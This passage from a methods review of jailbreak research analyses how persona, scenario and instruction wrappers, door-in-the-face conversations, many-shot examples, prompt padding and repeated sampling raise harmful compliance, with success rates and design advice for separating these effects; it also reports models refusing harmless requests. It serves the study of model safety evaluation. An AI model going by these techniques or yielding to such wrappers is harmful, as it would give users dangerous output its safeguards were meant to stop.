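Without the persona, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions was +35.0 points. The scenario added 38.4 points when the instructions were present, so it must have added only about 3 points without them. The instructions added 53.7 points to the scenario but only about 19 to the direct request. This is close to the invented case in which the attack needs both components.

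With the persona present, the same interaction was −9.2. The three-model averages suggest why. When the prompt already has a persona, adding either the scenario or the closing instructions raises harmful compliance by about 33 points, to just over half. Adding the other then raises it by slightly less, about 29 points. The wrapper roughly needs two of its three components, and it doesn't matter much which two they are.

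A standard analysis that averaged the interaction over prompts with and without the persona would give about +13, which describes neither case. An experimenter would have found mild redundancy if every prompt included the persona, and strong synergy if none did.

Part of the negative figure may come from measuring in percentage points, since a rate that is already high has less room to rise. Using odds partly corrects for this. Averaged over the three models, adding the scenario without the persona multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.5 when the closing instructions are absent and by 5.4 when they are present. With the persona, it multiplies the odds by 4.7 when the closing instructions are absent and by 3.9 when they are present. The synergy between the scenario and the closing instructions without the persona is large on either scale, but their redundancy with the persona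 is slight when measured in odds.

Comparisons between combinations also depend on which outcome is measured. The refusal rate was 23.6% for the persona with the scenario and 23.7% for the scenario with the closing instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first and 65.8% for the second. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference.

Components don't always interact strongly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that translated two parts of harmful requests separately. Only one of the eight interactions tested was statistically significant for refusal, at about 5 points. A factorial experiment also reveals interactions only if researchers test for them in the analysis. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 combinations of two system messages and four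 manipulative styles, such as insults and demands for obedience, on harmless multiple-choice questions. They found that some styles had opposite effects on different models. But the regression they describe has no terms for pairs of styles, so it can't show whether insults work better alongside demands.

### How firm the figures are

Chowdhury and colleagues report that their judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses in the factorial experiment as uncertain. They therefore calculated how far each result could move if any or all of the uncertain labels changed, along with the labels of any responses the judge had classed as neither refusals nor harmful.

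| Effect on harmful compliance, in points | Estimate | 95% sampling interval | Widest label-error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with closing instructions present | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Closing instructions, with scenario present | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Persona, with both present | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–instructions interaction, no persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
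| The same interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The widest bounds are very pessimistic because they assume the labeling errors all count against the finding, whereas real errors would partly cancel out. The effects of the scenario and the closing instructions stay positive even in this worst case, which is strong evidence for both effects with the wordings tested. The sampling intervals are much narrower only because they assume the labels are correct.

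The persona's effect is the least certain of the three additions' effects, and other runs in the same paper give a separate reason to doubt it. Before editing the models' internal states, Chowdhury and colleagues recorded responses to prompts with and without the persona. These runs used only AdvBench requests, two of the four wrappers and a different judge. Averaged over the two wrappers, adding the persona to the other two components raised harmful compliance by about 12 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and lowered it by about 7 in Qwen2.5 and 9 in Qwen3. The average across the four models is almost zero. The two sets of runs differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree, but the finding that the persona adds 12 points isn't reliable.

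The researchers included or left out each segment whole, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the parts within a segment. The persona segment also describes an assignment, and the closing instructions combine a task, rules and a format. The segments also differ in length, and leaving one out shortens the prompt. The order never changed, so the closing instructions always came last, and their large effect may partly be due to their position.

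Leaving out a segment can also change how the rest of the prompt reads, for example if the closing instructions refer to a scenario that is no longer there. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in layered security systems, where removing one part changes the input that the others receive. Its remedy is to replace the part instead of deleting it. In a prompt, a researcher could replace the persona with neutral text of the same length. Another option is to vary length as a separate factor. The experiment on mathematical proofs in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) does this by crossing long and short prompts with the features of interest.

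### The missing system message

An earlier part of the same paper compares fully wrapped prompts with direct requests on larger sets of 520 and 400 requests. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the direct requests, depending on the model and the set, and between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over the wrappers.

For Llama and the two Qwen models, however, the direct requests came with a system message (text that a developer places before the user's own) telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts didn't. The drop in refusal for these models is therefore the combined effect of adding the wrapper and removing the system message. Gemma's format doesn't accept a system message, so only the wrapper changed.

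The factorial experiment removes this confound by treating the system message the same way in all eight combinations. Refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4% on average for the three models with published figures, so the missing message can't explain most of the drop, though it could account for some of the drop in the earlier comparison. Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much, because the two parts used different responses, request sets and scoring methods. Gemma's refusal rate for direct AdvBench requests was 52.7% in the earlier part and 98.8% in the factorial part, without a system message in either.

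Holding the system message constant also leaves open whether the wrapper would work differently under another one. A researcher could test this by making the system message a fourth factor. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology prompts, has a side experiment of this kind, which compares several system messages and includes an arm with none.

### What harmless counterparts can show

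Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart to every harmful request by hand, matching its topic, form and type of output. Without a wrapper, Llama refused 87.9% of the AdvBench requests and 1.9% of their counterparts, while Qwen2.5 refused 96.5% and 1.3%. These two models were evidently responding to the harmful goal, since the topic and form alone rarely caused a refusal. Gemma refused 52.7% and 18.1%, so topic or phrasing probably had more influence on its refusals.

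Benign counterparts can also show whether a wrapper produces harmful text regardless of the request. In the unedited runs with the scenario and closing instructions, the judge found harmful compliance in 74% to 96% of responses to harmful requests, depending on the model, and in 32% to 43% of responses to the benign counterparts.

Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the models drifted into harmful content, wrote defensive material that looked harmful, or received the wrong label. In any of these cases, some of what counts as compliance with a harmful request may have little to do with the request. Closing instructions that call for operational detail could produce such responses on any topic. Subtracting a component's effect on the counterparts from its effect on the harmful requests would better measure how it affects compliance with the request itself.

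The benign counterparts also show whether the model still works normally, which the refusal rate alone can miss. Under one wrapper, with the scenario and closing instructions, Llama refused almost none of the benign requests, but only 14.3% of its answers were useful and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

All this depends on how closely the counterparts match. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied whether models would open a web page to carry out a harmful request. They ran a factorial experiment on the request, neutralising or removing its topic, the operation it asked for and its demand for detail. Across seven open-weight models, the operation changed the rate of opening the page by 19 points, the topic by 8 and the demand for detail by 7. They caution that these edits also changed the wording and sometimes made the request less natural.

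One model, Mistral-7B, opened the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when asked simply to summarise the same page, it did so 95.3% of the time. Most of this gap remained when the harmful goal was removed. A closer counterpart kept the harmful topic and the structure of the prompt but gave the user a protective or educational goal, and Mistral-7B still opened the page only 33.4% of the time. The other six models opened it at least 99.7% of the time when given this counterpart.

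Poor counterparts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because refusing a supposedly benign request that is still harmful looks like excessive caution. Chowdhury and colleagues found one such request and one malformed request among their AdvBench pairs. Neither was in the factorial experiment, and dropping them from the later tests changed no result by more than 0.81 points. Nobody has independently checked the remaining counterparts.

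### When there are many components

Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so testing all of them takes 32 prompts per request with five components and 32,768 with fifteen. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced selection of the combinations, but this leaves some effects aliased, which means they can't be estimated separately.

The eight role-play averages show how serious this can be. Suppose a researcher could run only four of the eight prompts and chose the three with a single component and the one with all three. The estimated main effect of the persona would be

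(17.7 + 80.2)/2 − (19.3 + 26.4)/2 = 26.1 points

Had the researcher chosen the other four prompts, the estimate would be

(50.5 + 50.9)/2 − (13.9 + 65.8)/2 = 10.9 points

The full design gives a persona effect of 18.5. Neither half can separate that effect from the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions, so the estimate is too high in one half and too low in the other. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) recommends this half-design only if interactions between pairs of factors are negligible, and here they plainly aren't.

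A half-design is safer with five components. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and running each twice. In this design, the effect of a single change is mixed only with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one. One change reduced the model's error when added alone but did almost nothing on average in the combinations tested. Repeating the runs showed how noisy the results were, but Sengupta notes that repetition cannot separate mixed effects.

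Statisticians usually justify such designs by assuming that interactions among three or more factors are small. That assumption may not hold for jailbreaks. In the role-play results, adding the persona changed the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions from +35.0 to −9.2 points, a three-way interaction of −44 points.

If there are many components, a researcher can screen them first and then run a full factorial on the promising ones. *TCARD* (2026) describes a screening experiment on 15 optional instructions for solving mathematics problems. Every prompt contained three of the instructions, in a fixed order, and each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Such a screen can easily miss a component that works only with one particular other component, because many pairs appear rarely or never.

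Fractional designs also save less than they seem to. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) notes that, for the same total number of observations, a half-design has twice as many per combination as the full design. If the effects are the same for every unit, the two designs give equally precise estimates. The half-design saves only the work of preparing more combinations, and a script can assemble 32 prompts from five blocks of text almost as easily as 16. With five or six components, it is therefore usually better to run every combination and collect fewer responses to each.

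## Experiments on order, earlier turns and length

Factorial experiments like the role-play one usually keep the components in the same order, and the prompt gets longer as components are added. Testing the effects of order and length therefore requires separate control arms.

Conversations make the problem worse. Suppose a user asks a question, gets a reply and then sends the request being tested. Compared with the direct request, this conversation has more text, an established topic and a precedent in the model's earlier reply, which may be a helpful answer or a refusal. Any of these might change the next reply, and comparing the conversation only with the direct request can't separate their effects.

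### Asking for less after a refusal

In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment on people, it raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tested it on language models with four arms, all ending in the same small request, word for word:

- **Direct request:** the small request is the whole conversation.
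- **Related refusal:** the user first makes a larger version of the same request, which the model usually refuses.
- **Harmless question:** the user first asks a factual question on the same topic, which the model answers.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the user first makes the larger request from another item, on a different topic.

The model's own first reply stays in the conversation. Each of the 60 items asks for an unflattering opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The larger version asks the model to rank every airline, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool. Models often decline such requests, but the answers aren't dangerous, so the experiment tests refusal more than serious misuse.

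Jordan ran ten replicates of every item in every arm on nine models. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as compliance. The table gives compliance in per cent and differences in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Direct request | Harmless question first | Related refusal first | Related refusal minus direct | Related refusal minus harmless question |
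|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 | +32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 | +32.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 | +39.7 |
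| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 | +8.3 |

Compared with the direct request, the technique makes four Claude models more likely to answer and makes Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to. The differences for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the direct requests at similar rates, but the same opening raises Opus 5's rate and lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

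#### The wrong baseline

The harmless question lowers compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. A researcher who used that arm as the baseline would conclude that the technique works on every model, since every number in the last column is positive. The effect would change from negative to positive on four models, and on GPT-5 mini a 5-point difference that may be noise would become a 40-point gain.

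A claim that the technique raises compliance has to use the direct request as its baseline, because a user can always skip the opening. It is easy to choose the harmless question instead, because it matches the treatment in topic and number of turns, which the direct request doesn't. That comparison is valid, but it tests only whether a refused larger request is a better opening than a harmless one.

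#### Any refusal, or this one

The related and unrelated refusals are the best-matched pair of arms in the study. Each of the 60 larger requests opens ten conversations in each arm, so the openings have the same typical length and tone, and each model declined them at nearly the same rate in both arms (within 1.7 points). All nine models complied more often after the related refusal, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant for seven.

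Compared with the direct request, the unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 by 16.8 points, a little under half of the technique's gain, even though the user hadn't conceded anything. It raised compliance by 10.7 points on Opus 4.5 and lowered it by 12 to 31 points on five other models.

Jordan attributes the related refusal's advantage to the concession. That may be right, but the related opening also avoids a change of subject. A better test would open with a refused request about the same airlines that isn't a larger version of the final request. Jordan points out that the experiment also lacks an arm that opens with an unrelated harmless question, which would show how much changing the subject lowers the success rate when nothing has been refused.

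### When the model doesn't refuse the first request

An experimenter can send the larger request but can't make the model refuse it. On Opus 5, only 57.5% of the first replies were outright refusals according to both judges. An experimenter may want to discard the other trials because the technique never really took place in them.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients don't take their pills. An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. A per-protocol analysis keeps only those who followed the plan. People who take their pills tend to differ from people who don't, so the remaining patients are no longer comparable with the control group.

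The Opus 5 results show how large the distortion can be. The model complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal, and about 97% or 98% of the time in the remaining trials. The trials with a refusal come more often from items on which Opus 5 is reluctant anyway, so comparing their 42.3% with the 29.3% for direct requests understates the effect. The difference is only 13 points, while the intention-to-treat figure is 36.5. When Jordan compared each item with itself, the effect in the refused trials was 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every trial had equal weight.

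Within one item, the selection causes less bias than it would in medicine, because which runs of an identical prompt begin with a refusal is largely due to chance. But 11 of the 60 items drop out entirely, so the estimate applies to a narrower set of requests.

Intention-to-treat also has a drawback, which is that it measures the effect of sending the larger request, whatever the model then does. Jordan read 15 of the first replies from Opus 5 and found that four had already given the full ranking. A model that has just ranked every airline is unlikely to refuse to name the worst one. The 36.5 figure therefore suits a developer who wants to know what happens when users open with the larger request. The figures from the refused trials are probably closer to the psychological effect of a refusal followed by a concession, even though those trials are a selected group.

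The choice of analysis can also affect whether a result looks significant. In a second experiment, on requests from public benchmarks, the intention-to-treat effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro was −6.7 points, with an interval that included zero. Keeping only the trials with a refused opening changed the estimate to −16.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Researchers should choose the main analysis before seeing either result.

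### What the request asks for

That second experiment used requests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It covered six models and 399 combinations of model and request, with one replicate per arm. The technique produced no significant gain on any model. On Opus 5 the estimate fell from +36.5 to −13.3 points, but the new estimate is based on only 30 requests and its interval is wide, from about −33 to +7.

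The harmless question no longer lowered compliance either. The 17.8-point drop therefore seems specific to the opinion items rather than a general effect of conversation, so it is weak evidence of what a harmless opening would have done in the commitment experiment by Meincke and colleagues.

Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, while the opinion items asked only for a judgement. Jordan suspected that this was why the two sets behaved differently. To test this, Jordan had a model rewrite refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Of 265 rewritten requests, each sent four times, the target models answered 263 every time. Counting every disagreement between the judges against the rewriting lowers this to 257.

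Some of the originals would also have passed four times in a row by luck, since the models had occasionally answered them before. Jordan calculated that luck would account for about 29 of the 265, too few to explain the result.

As with the verse rewrites, though, the rewriting could have changed other things, such as the tone or the number of alarming words. Jordan acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control in which the same model paraphrases the request but still asks for the usable material. Paraphrase alone is unlikely to have removed nearly every refusal, but it could account for part of the change.

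The test also provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because the user gets an explanation rather than the instructions. The past-tense rewrites sometimes had the same problem, which a judge can detect only by comparing the reply with the original request.

### Writing the model's replies in advance

An experimenter who wants every conversation to contain a refusal can write the earlier turns, including the model's replies. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used invented histories with 50 real questions of ambiguous purpose from a computer security forum. In each history, the user had already asked the same question twice, and the model had either answered both times or refused both times. Across eight models, compliance was 75.3% for the direct request, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented answers.

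About three quarters of the 23-point gap between requests made after answers and those made after refusals comes from refusals lowering compliance. Without the direct-request condition, the whole gap would look like an effect of getting the model to agree first. In a smaller repeat with 20 questions, five models and three runs per condition, compliance was 93.0% for direct requests, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after answers. Compliance again fell after refusals but didn't rise after answers, though a direct rate of 93% left little room for a rise.

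A further test with 20 questions used invented replies of matched length to separate the effect of precedent from that of topic. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after helpful answers about resetting a password and 77% after helpful answers to the same question, so most of the 35-point gap doesn't depend on the topic. The test didn't include a compliance rate for asking these 20 questions directly, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from helpful answers raising compliance and how much from refusals lowering it.

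Invented histories avoid the intention-to-treat problem because every conversation in an arm contains exactly the same text, but the model might not write such replies itself. Jordan's method has the opposite strength and weakness, so the two designs complement each other.

Yang, Hong and colleagues also tried a dialogue that worked through the task in steps before asking for another version of the result. Compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, but the last message differed from the direct request, so this arm changed the request as well as the history. On GPT-5.6 Sol, compliance rose from 44 of 75 requests to 59. The provider's filter had blocked 19 of the direct requests and none of the dialogues, which is enough to explain the increase without any change in the model's own behaviour.

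#### Finding the turn that matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, have a useful method for longer conversations, although they measured performance on ordinary tasks such as coding, not refusal. They replayed the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with a one-word acknowledgement. On 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. This also shortened the conversations, so they repeated the acknowledgement to match the word count of the original reply. The gain was still 0.068, so shortening didn't cause it.

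They then replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. About 58% of the replacements made no difference, 32% helped and 11% hurt. Applying the same procedure to a multi-turn jailbreak would show which of the model's replies the attack depends on. It can't show how a real user would have responded to a different reply, because the user's messages stay fixed.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends a simpler set of arms: the full history, the user's turns alone, and the final turn alone. Comparing them separates the effect of the user's earlier messages from the effect of the model's replies. Counting turns alone is much less informative. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn, but the user's messages also changed over those turns, so the paper does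 not treat the accumulated conversation as the sole cause.

### Many examples or much text

A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and puts the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that it worked better with more examples, and that changes in format, style and subject didn't stop it. Their explanation is that the model picks up the pattern of behaviour from the examples. But each added example also makes the prompt longer, so the extra length could explain the improvement instead.

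Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effect of the number of examples from that of length by using examples of different sizes. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, with each set filling about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). This let them change the length while keeping the number of examples fixed, or the reverse. They tested 50 requests on six main models. The table gives success rates for the two models on which the attack worked well at full length.

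| Examples | Approximate length in tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,000 | 2% | 68% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 128 | 128,000 | 92% | 88% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 87% | 85% |
| 2,048 | 128,000 | 64% | 80% |

At full length, using sixteen times as many examples did not raise the success rate, and clearly lowered it on Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the number of examples alone is not the cause. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the primary factor, but the table doesn't quite fit that, because success on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 68% to 4% before rising to 88%. A more accurate conclusion is that something changed near the longest input these two models accept. The sets also differ in the length of each example, which is unavoidable if the number of examples and the total length are to vary independently.

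On the other four models, success at full length was 14% or less with every set, and on two of them it was zero. The evidence for the broad claim about length therefore comes from two of the six models.

Most of these runs began with an instruction to ignore the usual rules, which could have contributed to the jailbreak's success. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, 512 examples at full length still succeeded on 92% of requests for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Llama 3.1 70B. The instruction to ignore the rules wasn't necessary in those prompts, though it made a large difference in shorter ones.

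#### Whether the examples have to be harmful

Kim and colleagues also filled the same space with harmless questions and answers. This makes it possible to split the rise in success into two parts:

Total rise = (harmless examples − no examples) + (harmful examples − harmless examples)

On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was about 10% with no examples, 71% with harmless examples and 87% with harmful ones. Harmless examples raised success by about 60 points, and harmful ones raised it by 16 more. On Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 3%, 33% and 85%, so harmless examples raised success by 30 points and harmful ones by another 52. Length seems to matter more than content on Qwen, while content seems to matter more on Llama.

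On Llama 3.1 70B, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones in shorter prompts but clearly worse at full length. The paper's summary nevertheless says that harmless examples do as well or better, especially on Llama models. Harmless examples also aren't neutral, since they show an assistant that always answers. Plain prose and meaningless placeholder text are better controls for length, though Kim and colleagues found that these too could raise success on some models.

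They report that topic had little influence, but with the context full, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% to 100% across six single-topic sets. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 different harmful examples had a 31% success rate, compared with 1% for repetitions of identical ones. On the Llama models, repetition tended to do better than variety.

The order of the examples made less difference. Kim and colleagues shuffled them and ran each condition five times, and the results at full length typically varied by only a few points. But the request always came last, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of its position.

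#### Two measures of success

Part of the disagreement with Anil and colleagues may come from what each group measured. Besides the share of harmful replies, the 2024 study used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful reply, which falls as the model assigns that reply a higher probability. It found a power law, roughly

NLL ≈ C · n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples and C and α are constants fitted to the data. A steady fall in NLL need not produce any successful attacks. If a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its NLL halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model will still almost never give it.

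This seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 8B. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on that model. Kim and colleagues also saw its NLL fall as they added examples, but the attack success rate stayed near zero. So the number of examples can affect a model's probabilities as the 2024 account predicts without determining whether the attack succeeds on that model.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives harmful content a larger role than Kim and colleagues do. In tests on seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4, jailbreaks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples rose and as their share of all the examples rose. Harmless examples counteracted the harmful ones. The share can be changed without changing the prompt's length, which helps separate the effect of harmful content from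 that of length.

How the prompt presents the examples may also matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns broad misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks, found that harmful answers in the context led to misbehaviour when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. A control that replaces a series of assistant replies with an essay changes the presentation as well as the content.

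### Length without examples

Long inputs can change how often models refuse, even when the inputs contain no examples. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell. Its final rate was about 10% according to the abstract, but about half the starting rate according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

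Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its scores fell sharply on both harmful and harmless tasks, reaching zero on the harmless ones at 200,000 tokens. The lower refusal rate therefore didn't make it more useful for harm. Someone who recorded only refusals would have mistaken the agent's failure for compliance.

Researchers can also make the reverse mistake. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusal rate on harmless questions with false premises rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. A researcher who tested only harmful requests might have attributed such a rise to better safety behaviour. Testing benign counterparts at every length guards against both errors.

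Hadeliya and colleagues also varied the kind of padding and its position. On GPT-4.1-nano, coherent text hurt performance on harmful tasks less than random tokens did, and descriptions of other tasks hurt it most. Performance also fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before, so two prompts with the same words and length can produce different results.

### Arms that separate length, position and content

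These studies suggest experimental arms that would show which property of a long prompt matters. Each arm changes one property of the full attack and keeps the others as constant as possible.

| Arm | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler of equal length | Content | Length, number of turns, position of the request |
| The same passages in shuffled order | Order | Length, content, position of the request |
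| The request at the start, middle or end | Position of the request | Length, content, order of the other passages |
| Fewer but longer examples | Number of examples | Total length, topic, harmfulness |

The direct request should accompany them, as in any matched comparison. Length is best measured in the target model's tokens, because two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Several kinds of filler are better than one, because the padding results show that models respond differently to a repeated word, random tokens and an essay, even though all three are neutral in some sense.

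Moving the request also changes its distance from any instructions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a benchmark that scatters the relevant facts at random through unrelated text. The harmful aim stays fixed, and the added text is zero, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens long. Random placement prevents one lucky position from determining the result. But the facts are also further apart in the longer versions, so the benchmark varies length and dispersion together.

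A prompt with three components has only six possible orders, so a researcher can run them all. Three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) are enough to put each component in each position once. Conversations are harder to shuffle because a later turn may refer to an earlier one and make no sense if it comes first. In that case it's better to move only the turns that can stand alone, so that every version of the conversation still makes sense.

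Resolving the dispute over many-shot attacks requires varying the numbers of harmful and harmless examples separately. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) does this to test whether compliance depends on the total number of examples, the number of harmful ones, or both. Adding harmless examples also adds text, so the experiment would also have to vary the size of the examples, as Kim and colleagues did. Testing three numbers of harmful examples, three numbers of harmless examples and two sizes would require 18 arms, which is feasible on the open models that both sides have used.

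## Search budget and judging as rival explanations

A comparison between two arms of an experiment can mislead even when their prompts match in length, tone and topic, if one arm got more attempts or the judge made different mistakes on each. Readers can't detect either problem from the prompts. Both are common because researchers tend to publish an attack as a complete procedure, with its own number of retries and its own judge.

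### What extra attempts do to a success rate

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails to comply on all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so

Best-of-k success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 60% with 90 and 98% with 392, even though the model is no more likely to comply with any single attempt.

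Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The first method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. The second method searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and it got one response per request. The reported success rates on Llama 2 13B were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. The first method may be better, but these figures can't show that, because its rate counts the best of 392 responses to each request and the second method's rate counts only one. A fairer test would also give the second method 392 chances per request, using the strings it had tried during its search.

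Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. One of those settings was temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. On Llama 2 13B, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. So most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings came from combining random output with many attempts.

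The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays the same. Suppose the model always answers 20 out of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. The one-shot and best-of-49 rates are then both 20%. Now suppose the model answers each of the 100 requests one time in five. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Putting the average one-shot rate into the formula is therefore a mistake unless all the requests are equally hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting p vary from request to request.

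Giving both arms the same k makes the comparison fair, but the size of the effect still depends on k. Suppose a persona raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 on every request. The gain is 5 points with one attempt and 25 points with ten, but only 7 points with fifty, because by then nearly every request succeeds in either arm. A study that reported only best-of-50 rates would make the persona look almost irrelevant. One-shot rates are usually better for finding out what a component does, and best-of-k rates for estimating what a persistent attacker could get.

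### Asking the plain request again

If an attack gets 50 attempts, the direct request should get 50 too. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with the 160 requests they had re-examined. In the original evaluation on Llama 2 7B, direct requests sent once succeeded 31% of the time, while the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request. When the researchers sent each direct request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

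If the results are taken at face value, repetition alone would account for 52 of the 57 points that the jailbreak seemed to add. But the two studies used different judges, so the remaining 5 points may not reflect a real advantage. A temperature of 2.0 is also far above what most people use, and judges may misread the strange text that such random sampling produces.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 direct requests from AdvBench on the same older model, Llama 2 7B. They used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, a language model that scored the responses against a rubric found at least one success for half of the requests. One author read the responses and put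 the figure at about 42%, but this was an informal check with no written criteria.

If all 50 requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce that result. A test that tried each of the 50 requests once would usually record no successes at that rate. An attack that makes 100 attempts per request could therefore raise the measured success rate on this model from 0% to 50% even if its wrapper had no effect.

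The baseline has to match the attack in generation settings as well as number of attempts. The one-shot baseline is also worth keeping, because comparing it with the matched baseline shows what repetition adds. The difference between the matched baseline and the attack then shows what the wrapper adds.

#### Counting attempts

It isn't always obvious what an equal budget would be. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that puts the request in a fictional scenario with one that keeps rewording it. On Vicuna-7B, the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and rewording succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%.

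Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of responses. To reduce the rewording attack's budget, the researchers also cut its separate searches from five to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The attack also makes extra model calls to write and check its prompts, so it needs more calls than the fictional scenario to get five responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets and counting the extra calls separately. A curve of success against k lets readers make comparisons that the researchers didn't think of.

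### Five attacks under the same conditions

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) controlled both the budget and the judge for five multi-turn attacks. It tested the attacks on four target models with 159 HarmBench requests, using the same model to write all the attack prompts. Under the large budget, each attack kept settings based on its original paper and had up to 50 exchanges with the target model. Under the small budget, each had at most 10 exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts.

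They scored each attack with its own judge and then with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree that it had succeeded. The two budgets and two scoring rules make a 2×2 factorial design. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5 in per cent.

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
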